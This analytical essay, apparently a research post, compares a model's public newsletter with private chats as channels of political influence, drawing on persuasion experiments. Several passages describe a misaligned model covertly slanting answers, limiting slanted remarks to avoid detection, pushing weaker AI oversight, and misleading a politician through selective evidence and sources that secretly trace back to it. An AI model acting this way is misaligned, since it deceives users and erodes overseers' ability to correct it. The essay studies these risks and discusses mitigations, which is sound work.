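Renault and colleagues tested how such answers affect readers in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*. AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the researchers named the model, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks, but not to Perplexity's. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

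Readers may trust these answers more than they should. Grok's ratings of a sample of 100 posts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. People who used chatbots to check rumours during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 encountered more falsehoods, according to eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*.

Grok may also have weakened Community Notes, a human check on what people read on X. Volunteers write corrections, which become visible once contributors with different rating histories agree that they are helpful. The news site Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who extended the system's earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without Grok. They found that requests for notes, notes written and the number of contributors all fell below that trend in the three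 months after Grok's launch.

Grok may not have caused the decline. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a helpful note. Helpful notes took a median of 21 hours to appear, which gave people a reason to ask Grok instead. If volunteers stop writing corrections because a model seems to do it for them, fewer people will be left to correct the model's mistakes.

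### The "white genocide" episode

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. People noticed at once and shared examples. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing those instructions.

Readers could see that something was wrong without access to xAI's logs, because they could compare public threads and find the same strange remarks in many of them. Someone who saw one of these remarks in a private chat might have taken it for a random error.

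However, Grok's slant was very crude. The covert assistant in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues was much subtler, and users became only slightly more suspicious. A model that argued for looser AI rules only when someone asked about AI rules would be even harder to catch, because it would never have to change the subject.

Public answers at least let outsiders look for that kind of slant. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same posts, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. A researcher could check whether such disagreements cluster on one subject, which would show where to look for a slant but not which model had it.

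### Accounts that hide their author

Some influence campaigns use models to write for accounts that pose as people, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, described five operations that spread very little. Anthropic described a more ambitious one in 2025. A commercial operator had used Claude to run about a hundred political personas on Facebook and X, and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

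These reports probably understate what the best operations achieve, because a laboratory can describe only the ones it catches. They also count interactions such as likes, which people can give without changing their minds. Still, a fake persona has to build an audience from nothing, whereas Opus 3's first essay appears from Reletter's counts to have received about a thousand likes because people were curious about what a retired model would write.

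### Whether a label reduces persuasion

Every reader of a newsletter in a model's own name can see that an AI wrote it. In a labelling experiment, Gallegos and colleagues showed more than 1,500 Americans AI-written messages about policies and varied what they said about the author. People mostly believed the labels. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and labelling them as AI-written did not significantly change the effect.

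An AI author may have some advantages. Research at Stanford suggests that people can be more open to an opposing view when it comes from an AI, and Tomaino found that people argue back less with an AI than with a person. One plausible reason is that people see an AI as neutral.

Persuasion doesn't depend on trusting AI, either. In Costello and colleagues' study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, greater trust may have helped modestly, but the conversations also worked on people without it. If someone believes a theory because of a particular piece of evidence, a good rebuttal of that evidence can work whoever wrote it.

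### Perceived bias and warnings

People respond quite differently to an AI when they have reason to think it is biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison had GPT-4.1 try to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that developers had trained ChatGPT on data skewed towards the other party's sources. A stronger version of this message added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

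Among people who saw no message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 steps on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 steps among those who saw the lighter message and 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one, so the messages reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who fully reversed their view was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the stronger one. Another group read a neutral message, which said that models can have biases that AI companies try to correct and didn't mention a party. Both partisan messages reduced persuasion significantly more than the neutral one, so the direction of the supposed bias seems to matter.

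The people who read the stronger message stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote and argued more. This fits Tomaino's finding if people are usually less wary of an AI because it seems neutral, and become warier when they learn that it may not be.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning mentioned no political party. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked with GPT-4.1 about housing policy or with Grok 4.5 about one of fifteen political questions.

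The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). It had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take, but this did not make the warning significantly more effective.

The 48% reduction is less precise than its interval suggests. Participants who received no warning moved by about 8.4 points on average, so a 48% reduction should be about 4 points. Pooling the results in points gave a reduction of only 2.1 (interval 0.7 to 3.4). The two estimates differ because opinions moved much more on some topics than on others, so applying the 48% to a topic with an unusually large effect is risky.

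The 48% figure could also be too low. The model nearly always argued against a person's starting view, and people who give extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones when asked again. A warning can't prevent that shift, so it may have removed more than half of the real persuasion.

### Disliking AI outreach

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they considered very important. The imagined contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and was meant either to inform or to persuade.

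In both countries, people judged contact by an AI to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their autonomy. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaign contact and thought worse of the organisation responsible. People also reacted negatively, in similar ways, to open attempts to persuade them, even when a human made the attempt.

AI did consistently worse on five of the study's six outcomes. The exception was how willing people were to take part in the conversation, so people may disapprove of AI campaigning without being much less likely to respond to it. But nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to answer a real message, and people often predict their own behaviour badly.

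### How the findings fit together

AI labels have little effect on persuasion, warnings cut it by a quarter to a half, and people say they dislike being contacted by an AI. The studies gave people different information and measured different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

A label identifies the author. Someone reading about a carbon tax can judge whether the argument makes sense without knowing who wrote it, so the label gives them little reason to change their judgement. But they can't tell from the text what the author left out. A warning about bias or selective evidence addresses this problem, and it gives people a reason to discount even true claims.

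Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured whether people approve of a practice, and approval mostly affects whether they pay attention. In the labelling experiment, all participants had already agreed to read the message. A label could therefore shrink a newsletter's audience without making its essays less persuasive to the people who read them. Subscribers have also chosen to receive the newsletter, so they should object less than people a campaign contacts uninvited.

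In the earlier *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect. This seems to contradict the effect of warnings, but the experiment could not reliably detect a 48% reduction, which would have been about 5 points. Everyone in Lin and colleagues' trial was warned, so it can't show how much more persuasive the AI might have been if voters had not known its aim.

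For a model with its own newsletter, then, reputation probably matters more than the label. If an essay moves readers by 6.5 points and warnings work as well in print as in conversation, a 28% reduction would leave an effect of about 4.7 points, and a 48% reduction about 3.4. The reduction could be larger in print, because a suspicious reader who thinks of an objection gets no reply.

The effect of a warning might also wear off, since readers who like a newsletter may learn to skip the notice above each issue. Participants in both studies read a warning just before a single conversation, and neither study tested what happens when people see the same one repeatedly for months.

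In the deals that Redwood Research describes, a model might receive a newsletter in return for showing that it is misaligned. If the developer made this public, readers would know something far more damaging about the author than anything in these experiments. If a misaligned model published without having been caught, its readers would have no particular reason to doubt it.

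## How much a public channel would add

A model with a newsletter would usually still talk with people privately, so the newsletter's importance depends on how much influence it adds to those conversations. Multiplying the number of people each channel reaches by how much it changes their views gives a rough estimate.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a language model writes a newsletter with 50,000 attentive readers, and an essay in it raises their support for a policy by 5 percentage points. The policy gains 2,500 supporters. If 100 million people use the same model as an assistant, and its covert remarks raise their support by 1 point, the policy gains a million supporters, 400 times as many. To match that with the same 5-point effect, the newsletter would need 20 million readers.

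The 1-point figure is the best estimate from the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, although its interval includes zero. The 5-point figure is a guess, and evidence from human media suggests it is on the high side.

### Changing the assumptions

| Scenario | Readers or users | Effect in percentage points | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, just after one essay | 50,000 | 5 | 2,500 |
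| Newsletter, ten months after one essay | 50,000 | 0.7 | 350 |
| Newsletter, an essay on the subject every month | 50,000 | 8.3 | 4,200 |
| Very popular account, one post | 5 million | 1.3 | 65,000 |
| Very popular account, a post on the subject every month | 5 million | 2.2 | 110,000 |
| Private chats, subject comes up often | 100 million | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Private chats, subject rarely comes up | 100 million | 0.1 | 100,000 |

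The ten-month figure assumes that 14% of the effect remains, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. The monthly figures assume that 40% remains after one month and that each essay has the same effect as the first. The total effect just after each essay then rises from 5 points to 7, then 7.8, and approaches 5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 8.3 points. Nobody has tested whether repeated messages add up like this, and readers may tire of the argument.

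The popular account has 50 million followers, and a tenth of them read any given post. A short post has about a quarter of an essay's effect. The estimate adds nothing for repetition in private chats, because the 1-point figure already describes opinion after eight weeks of remarks.

The last row is probably the most relevant to AI policy. If people discuss AI regulation as rarely as participants in the field experiment discussed immigration, a model has about a tenth as many chances to argue about it as the covert assistant had to argue about basic income. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the effect shrinks in proportion.

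A misaligned model would also have to avoid detection. Among 100 million users, somebody is likely to notice a repeated slant and compare conversations with others. If the model made slanted remarks to only one user in twenty, it would gain 5,000 supporters on a rarely discussed subject, which is only twice the newsletter's total and far fewer than the popular account's.

The side the model takes matters too. The assistant in the field experiment argued against whatever each person believed, but a model with a political aim would push everyone in one direction. Opponents of basic income moved towards it by 0.057 SD, while supporters moved away from it by 0.022 SD. Velez and colleagues found that arguments in favour fitted more naturally into conversation. They made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is tentative, but some causes may be much easier for a covert model to promote than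 others.

Private chats therefore have a large advantage on common subjects and a much smaller one on subjects that users seldom raise. To overcome that advantage, a public channel would need a larger audience than any model's newsletter is known to have. One news site reported that Claude's Corner, Claude Opus 3's newsletter, had roughly 2,000 early subscribers. If all of them had read an essay and support for its position had risen by 5 percentage points, Claude Opus 3 would have gained about 100 supporters.

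Retired models are a partial exception. Few people still have private conversations with them, so a newsletter might account for most of their remaining influence.

### Choosing the subject

The calculation counts changes of opinion, but a public channel can also change what people talk about, which political scientists call agenda-setting. A model can choose the subject of a public essay, whereas in a private chat it mostly has to wait for that subject to come up.

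King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, tested whether even small outlets can do this. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. In each of 35 experiments, two to five of them wrote articles on the same subject, in a policy area such as immigration, climate or food policy. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose one for the articles to appear in.

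Each experiment produced about three extra articles, which added about 13,000 Twitter posts on the policy area over the week, or roughly 4,500 per article. The researchers describe this as a 62.7% increase relative to one day's posts, but it is a 10.4% increase relative to a whole week's. The effect was largest on the first day and had vanished by about the sixth.

The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. The articles may have changed people's minds, or they may only have prompted people who already agreed to speak up. The difference may not matter much for influence on politicians, because they see what people say in public, not what they privately think.

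The result is encouraging for small publishers, but it applies only partly to a model with a newsletter. The outlets already had readers and reputations, several published at the same time, and the researchers tended to choose quiet weeks. A model publishing alone would lack the reinforcement of other outlets. It might get extra attention for being an AI, although press coverage of Claude's Corner was mostly about the oddity of a retired model having a blog, not its arguments.

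Starting a debate also doesn't guarantee winning it. An essay arguing for looser supervision of AI would draw people who want stricter supervision into the discussion too. A misaligned model whose goal was weak rules might do better if hardly anyone thought about the rules.

News also seems to change people's factual beliefs more easily than their political views. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on about 15,000 participants in total, run with Focus Online, a large German news site. The experiments compared the effects of true and false news about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Whether the stories were true or false had a large effect on participants' factual beliefs, but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences.

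Printed writing could still change opinions. The experiments compared two versions of the news, and news stories, unlike the messages in the AI trials, are not written to persuade. But a model that used its newsletter only to report selected facts might change its readers' picture of AI without changing the rules they wanted. To change those, it would probably have to argue for a policy openly, which would make its aims easier to see.

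### People who do not use the model

About half of American adults use chatbots, so private conversations cannot reach the other half directly. A newsletter could, but people who avoid chatbots seem unlikely to subscribe to essays written by one.

Peterson and Allamong (2022), in *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, studied a similar problem for obscure news outlets. In two survey experiments with about 11,000 Americans, they asked which sources people would choose to read, then randomly assigned people to see an article from a familiar outlet, the same article under an unfamiliar outlet's name, or no article.

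People were far less willing to choose the unfamiliar outlets. But when they read the article anyway, it influenced them about as much as it did under a familiar name, even if they had preferred to avoid the unfamiliar source. Peterson and Allamong suggest that people judge unknown outlets neutrally and no longer trust well-known ones very much.

For AI authors, too, the main obstacle is probably getting people to read the text, since labeling it as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive to those who read it. But people may judge an AI less neutrally than they would an unknown newspaper, especially if they have read warnings about its bias.

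Journalists and officials could get around this obstacle by repeating a model's argument to their own audiences. In an informal look at a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, King and colleagues found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day, compared with a first-day increase of 19% from their small outlets. They picked a story that had little competition, so the comparison exaggerates the typical difference, but a mention in a major newspaper could clearly add more influence than a newsletter's own readership.

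In the worked example, if a newspaper repeated the argument to a million attentive readers and raised support among them by 1 percentage point, the model would gain 10,000 supporters, four times as many as from its subscribers. Users can also spread claims from private conversations with a chatbot, but a journalist can quote and link to a published essay. The journalist will also often ask a critic to respond, whereas a user repeating a chatbot's claim will not.

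### Knowing that others have heard it

People who read a public essay also know that other people have read it. Economists call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters when people want to act as others do. An official who privately favours looser AI rules may say nothing until colleagues seem to know the same argument and find it respectable.

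Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) describe a theory in which people who want to conform but are unsure what others think give public information more weight than its content deserves, because it helps them predict what others will do. A chatbot's private remark does not get this extra weight.

A 2013 field experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people, tried to measure the difference between hearing a message privately and hearing it publicly. The town's loudspeaker broadcast a soap opera that challenged violence against women, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some homes. Randomly chosen households out of range got the same programme on a CD, with hints that nobody else had it. Randomly chosen households within range were invited to listen together at a community meeting.

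People invited to the meeting scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than the CD group on an index of attitudes and actions opposing violence and supporting equality. They were also 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a women's support group. The CD contained the same words but had no detectable effect. This suggests the programme worked mainly by changing what people thought their neighbours would accept.

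The study was small, with 340 people in 200 households. The slopes, rather than random assignment, determined who lived within range of the loudspeaker, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People who attended the meeting could also discuss the programme afterwards. The publicity made people invited to the meeting more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, perhaps because they also learned how common it was.

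An AI newsletter would create less common knowledge than a loudspeaker in a small town, because its readers are scattered and open it at different times. They can still see from a subscriber count and public comments that other people read it. A post that most people in a profession had seen would come closer to the loudspeaker's effect.

The effect of a public channel also depends on the subject. Whether a town tolerates violence depends heavily on what people think their neighbours tolerate, while opinions on technical rules for testing AI probably depend less on what others think. A public channel might influence norms about AI itself more, such as whether it is embarrassing to cite a chatbot as an authority or to argue that AI systems deserve rights. Publicity could work against the model here too, because people may be reluctant to repeat an argument they find convincing if everyone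 knows it comes from an AI lobbying for its own interests.

### Building a regular audience

The Fox News Channel is a well-studied example of how a slanted outlet can influence a regular audience. It launched in October 1996, and cable companies had added it in about 20% of American towns by November 2000. They did so for business reasons that seem to have had little to do with local politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan used this uneven spread in *The Fox News Effect* to compare voting in 9,256 towns with and without the channel.

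Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that this added about 200,000 votes nationally, which may have decided the very close 2000 election. An earlier draft of their paper had found no effect, so the result may be sensitive to the data or method.

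Most people in these towns did not watch the channel, so its effect on viewers must have been larger. Fox News persuaded an estimated 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, if anyone who recalled watching in the past week counts as a viewer. The estimate rises to 11% to 28% if only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch count.

The 5 points in the worked example are within the lower range of the Fox News estimates, but a newsletter would be unlikely to match the channel's effect. Fox News broadcast around the clock for years, whereas a weekly essay takes a few minutes to read. The estimates also leave out viewers who were already Republicans, while the 5 points apply to all of a newsletter's readers, including those who already agree with it.

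Some of the other results suggest that a regular channel would have more influence than the simple sum indicates. Fox News's effect was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000, even though its slant should have been obvious by then. The effect also extended to Senate races that the channel hardly covered, so it seems to have shifted viewers' general outlook. A model that published regularly might also influence opinions on subjects it never wrote about.

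This seems to conflict with the experiments in which warnings about an AI's bias made it less persuasive. Perhaps people who keep watching a slanted channel do not mind the slant, or have stopped correcting for it. A model's subscribers might become equally comfortable with its views.

Competition would probably reduce the effect. Fox News had less influence in towns with more cable channels, and a newsletter competes with nearly everything else online. Cable viewers could also come across Fox News while changing channels, but people rarely find an unfamiliar newsletter by chance.

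Campaign adverts show how much a brief message changes people's views on something they already know well. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 adverts on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advert changed how favourably people saw a candidate by 0.05 steps on a five-step scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The largest single estimate in the intended direction was 0.43 steps, according to the paper's *Errata*, though some of that is probably chance because there were so many small experiments.

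If an essay were only as persuasive as these adverts, a newsletter with 50,000 readers would gain 350 supporters. Gaining a million would take more than 140 million readers. Effects measured outside surveys are also small. In a field experiment with adverts that people saw more than 1.1 million times, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

Velez and colleagues point out that eight weeks of covert AI persuasion had about the same effect as these adverts. So the large advantage of private chats in the worked example comes from the number of users and from the assumption that each essay is only five times as effective as the covert remarks. If essays are only as effective as adverts, the advantage is even greater.

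Adverts about famous presidential candidates are a pessimistic comparison, though. In the trials by Chen and colleagues, an advert about tuition fees for illegal immigrants moved opinion by 13.5 points. Most people know much less about AI regulation than they knew about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so an essay on it could move opinion more than the 2016 adverts did.

### What standing is worth

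If a model published good essays for years, people might come to treat it as a source worth consulting. Private conversations can earn the trust of individual users, but they do not give a model a public reputation for its views.

The evidence that reputation makes each argument more persuasive is mixed. *When do sources persuade* describes an experiment in which researchers invented a news outlet and varied how credible they made it look to participants. Greater credibility made its opinion pieces somewhat more persuasive on partisan topics, but not on a less political one. A good reputation might therefore do little to make an essay on AI regulation more persuasive where the issue is not yet partisan.

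Anand and colleagues similarly found that a newsroom's choice between true and false stories affected readers' knowledge only modestly more than a sponsor's choice did. Almost anyone can pay to place sponsored content on the same site as the newsroom's stories. The adverts in the 2016 experiments also worked about equally well whether a campaign or an outside group had paid for them.

Together with Peterson and Allamong's results, this suggests that standing helps more in attracting readers than in convincing them. It may be different for officials and specialists, whom none of these experiments studied, because they have to decide which of many technical arguments deserve a careful answer.

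### What the model gives up

A model writing for the public loses the back-and-forth of a conversation. In the expert trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders. A model writing an essay cannot find out why a particular opponent disagrees, and opponents can stop reading as soon as they are annoyed.

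A model that publishes essays also loses secrecy, since anyone can check them. If a misaligned model's essays consistently leaned towards weaker oversight, safety researchers could use them as evidence about its aims.

Private persuasion is much harder to study than public persuasion. Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot platform to measure it, whereas outsiders could analyse a newsletter from the day it launched.

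A model's public essays could also influence its successors, because developers train new models partly on text from the internet. Private chats could too, if a developer trains on them. This seems a minor concern for an openly attributed newsletter, because a few essays would be a tiny part of the training data, and developers could filter them out since they know where the model publishes. The persuasion trials provide no evidence on this.

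### Is the reach already there?

One can argue from the 400-to-1 ratio that a public channel adds little. A model that already talks with 100 million people barely expands its audience by gaining 50,000 readers, who are probably its users anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them, so a brilliant essay can't make up for a small audience. Anyone who wants the model's opinion can also ask for it.

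This argument holds for ordinary newsletters, but it treats users as an audience, when most of them want help with their own tasks. The model can reach all 100 million users only if it can raise its subject with them, and the field experiment showed that this seldom happens, even on a topic the researchers chose because it offered many openings. On a subject that users rarely mention, a public account with millions of readers could match or exceed the influence of private conversations.

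The argument also depends on whether the model would slant its private answers. If a model gave its users balanced answers and argued for its own views only in a column, the column would account for nearly all of its deliberate persuasion. That would be a large proportional increase, but the column would still persuade only a small number of people.

### Is attention what models lack?

Someone with the opposite view would say that language models already argue better than most people but lack an audience for the subjects they choose, which a public channel would give them. Small news outlets can start national discussions, unfamiliar sources persuade people who are induced to read them, and Fox News influenced elections by being available every day. A well-known model with a regular column could combine these advantages, and journalists would spread its best arguments for free.

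However, a model given a public channel may not attract an audience. The human outlets in these studies were successful ones that already had readers. Even Claude's Corner, which had an unusually well-publicised start, seems to have lost much of its early attention within weeks. The models' lead over expert humans also depended largely on writing speed, which is of little use to a columnist.

A public channel would probably add more influence if someone actively promoted it. If a developer put a model's column on the home screen of its chatbot app, the column could reach tens of millions of people at once, as private chats do, but on a subject that the model or the developer had chosen. This would be much riskier than a newsletter that people have to seek out, even if the essays were the same.

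### Is private advice the real danger?

Others would say that both sides of this debate focus on the wrong people, because a misaligned model does not need to persuade millions if it can influence a few people with power over AI, and it could do that best as an adviser they trust.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, imagines a politician whose AI tries to turn them against a longtime human adviser. The AI has been right before. When the politician ignored its warning about infrastructure, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it reports that the adviser is disloyal. A think tank report, emails from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff all seem to confirm this, but all of them trace back to the AI. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI offers only the weakest.

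The essay mainly argues that this would not feel like persuasion. The politician has good reasons to trust a source that is usually right, and rivals who double-check everything will be slower. Because the AI could tell the truth almost all the time and mislead only on the few decisions that matter to it, nobody would have any particular reason to be suspicious on a typical day. It might not have to lie, since it could choose which evidence to show.

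Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, written when GPT-3 was the leading language model, made some of the same points. It argued that selective reporting was probably a much bigger problem than fake news, and that tools that filter people's information or coach them in conversation could gradually make society worse at noticing its problems. The author expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, and defences to improve too, but thought small gains would still matter. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would turn out to be a more important problem than AI alignment.

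Advice is also a concern because an AI assistant can build a closer relationship with its users than a newsletter can with its readers. Friends and partners probably influence people's views more than strangers do, but each of them has limited time, whereas an assistant can spend hours every day with each of millions of people.

A commenter on the 2026 essay was not convinced that this would be catastrophic. The commenter pointed out that human technical advisers are often biased too. They exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political leanings, and politicians sometimes trust them too much, but democracies have survived these problems. The commenter also expected developers to control what their models say about the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned or conscious.

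The essay's author replied that an AI would assist politicians as well as advise them. It would summarise the documents and conversations they rely on, and it could advise many politicians at once. Human advisers have been less dangerous, the author argued, because politicians still did most of the thinking and could talk to people who disagreed. The author had in mind AIs that do every remote job better than people and make AI research a hundred times faster.

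The commenter accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable AIs on every question of strategy, but objected to calling this persuasion. The distinction matters for measuring and reducing the risk. If the problem is clever arguments, persuasion trials measure it and warnings may help. But an AI with quite ordinary persuasive skill could be dangerous if people stop checking its advice because it is competent, and a 14-minute conversation with a stranger is a poor test of that risk.

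There is little direct evidence. Participants in the field experiment did not rely on the assistant for their careers, and it mentioned basic income only in passing. Nobody has run a trial in which officials depend on a model for months and it then misleads them about one important decision.

Private advice seems to give a misaligned model more influence than a newsletter would, at least over specific decisions. Changing one sentence in a regulation could matter more than gaining 2,500 supporters, and refusing a model a newsletter would not stop it from making that change through private advice.

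The two channels could still reinforce each other. In the imagined case, the politician believes the AI partly because several other sources agree with it. A respected column could be one of those sources, and it could make an unusual policy seem acceptable before the model recommended it in private. But if the column ran under the model's own name, a careful official would see that the adviser and the columnist were the same model, which would not be obvious with an unsigned report.

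The 2026 essay suggests placing competing AIs where they can catch one another's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one model coordinate across a government. Such checks are easier to apply to a newsletter than to an AI adviser, because any outside model can read a public essay, while the advice an official receives may be confidential even from the company that built the AI.
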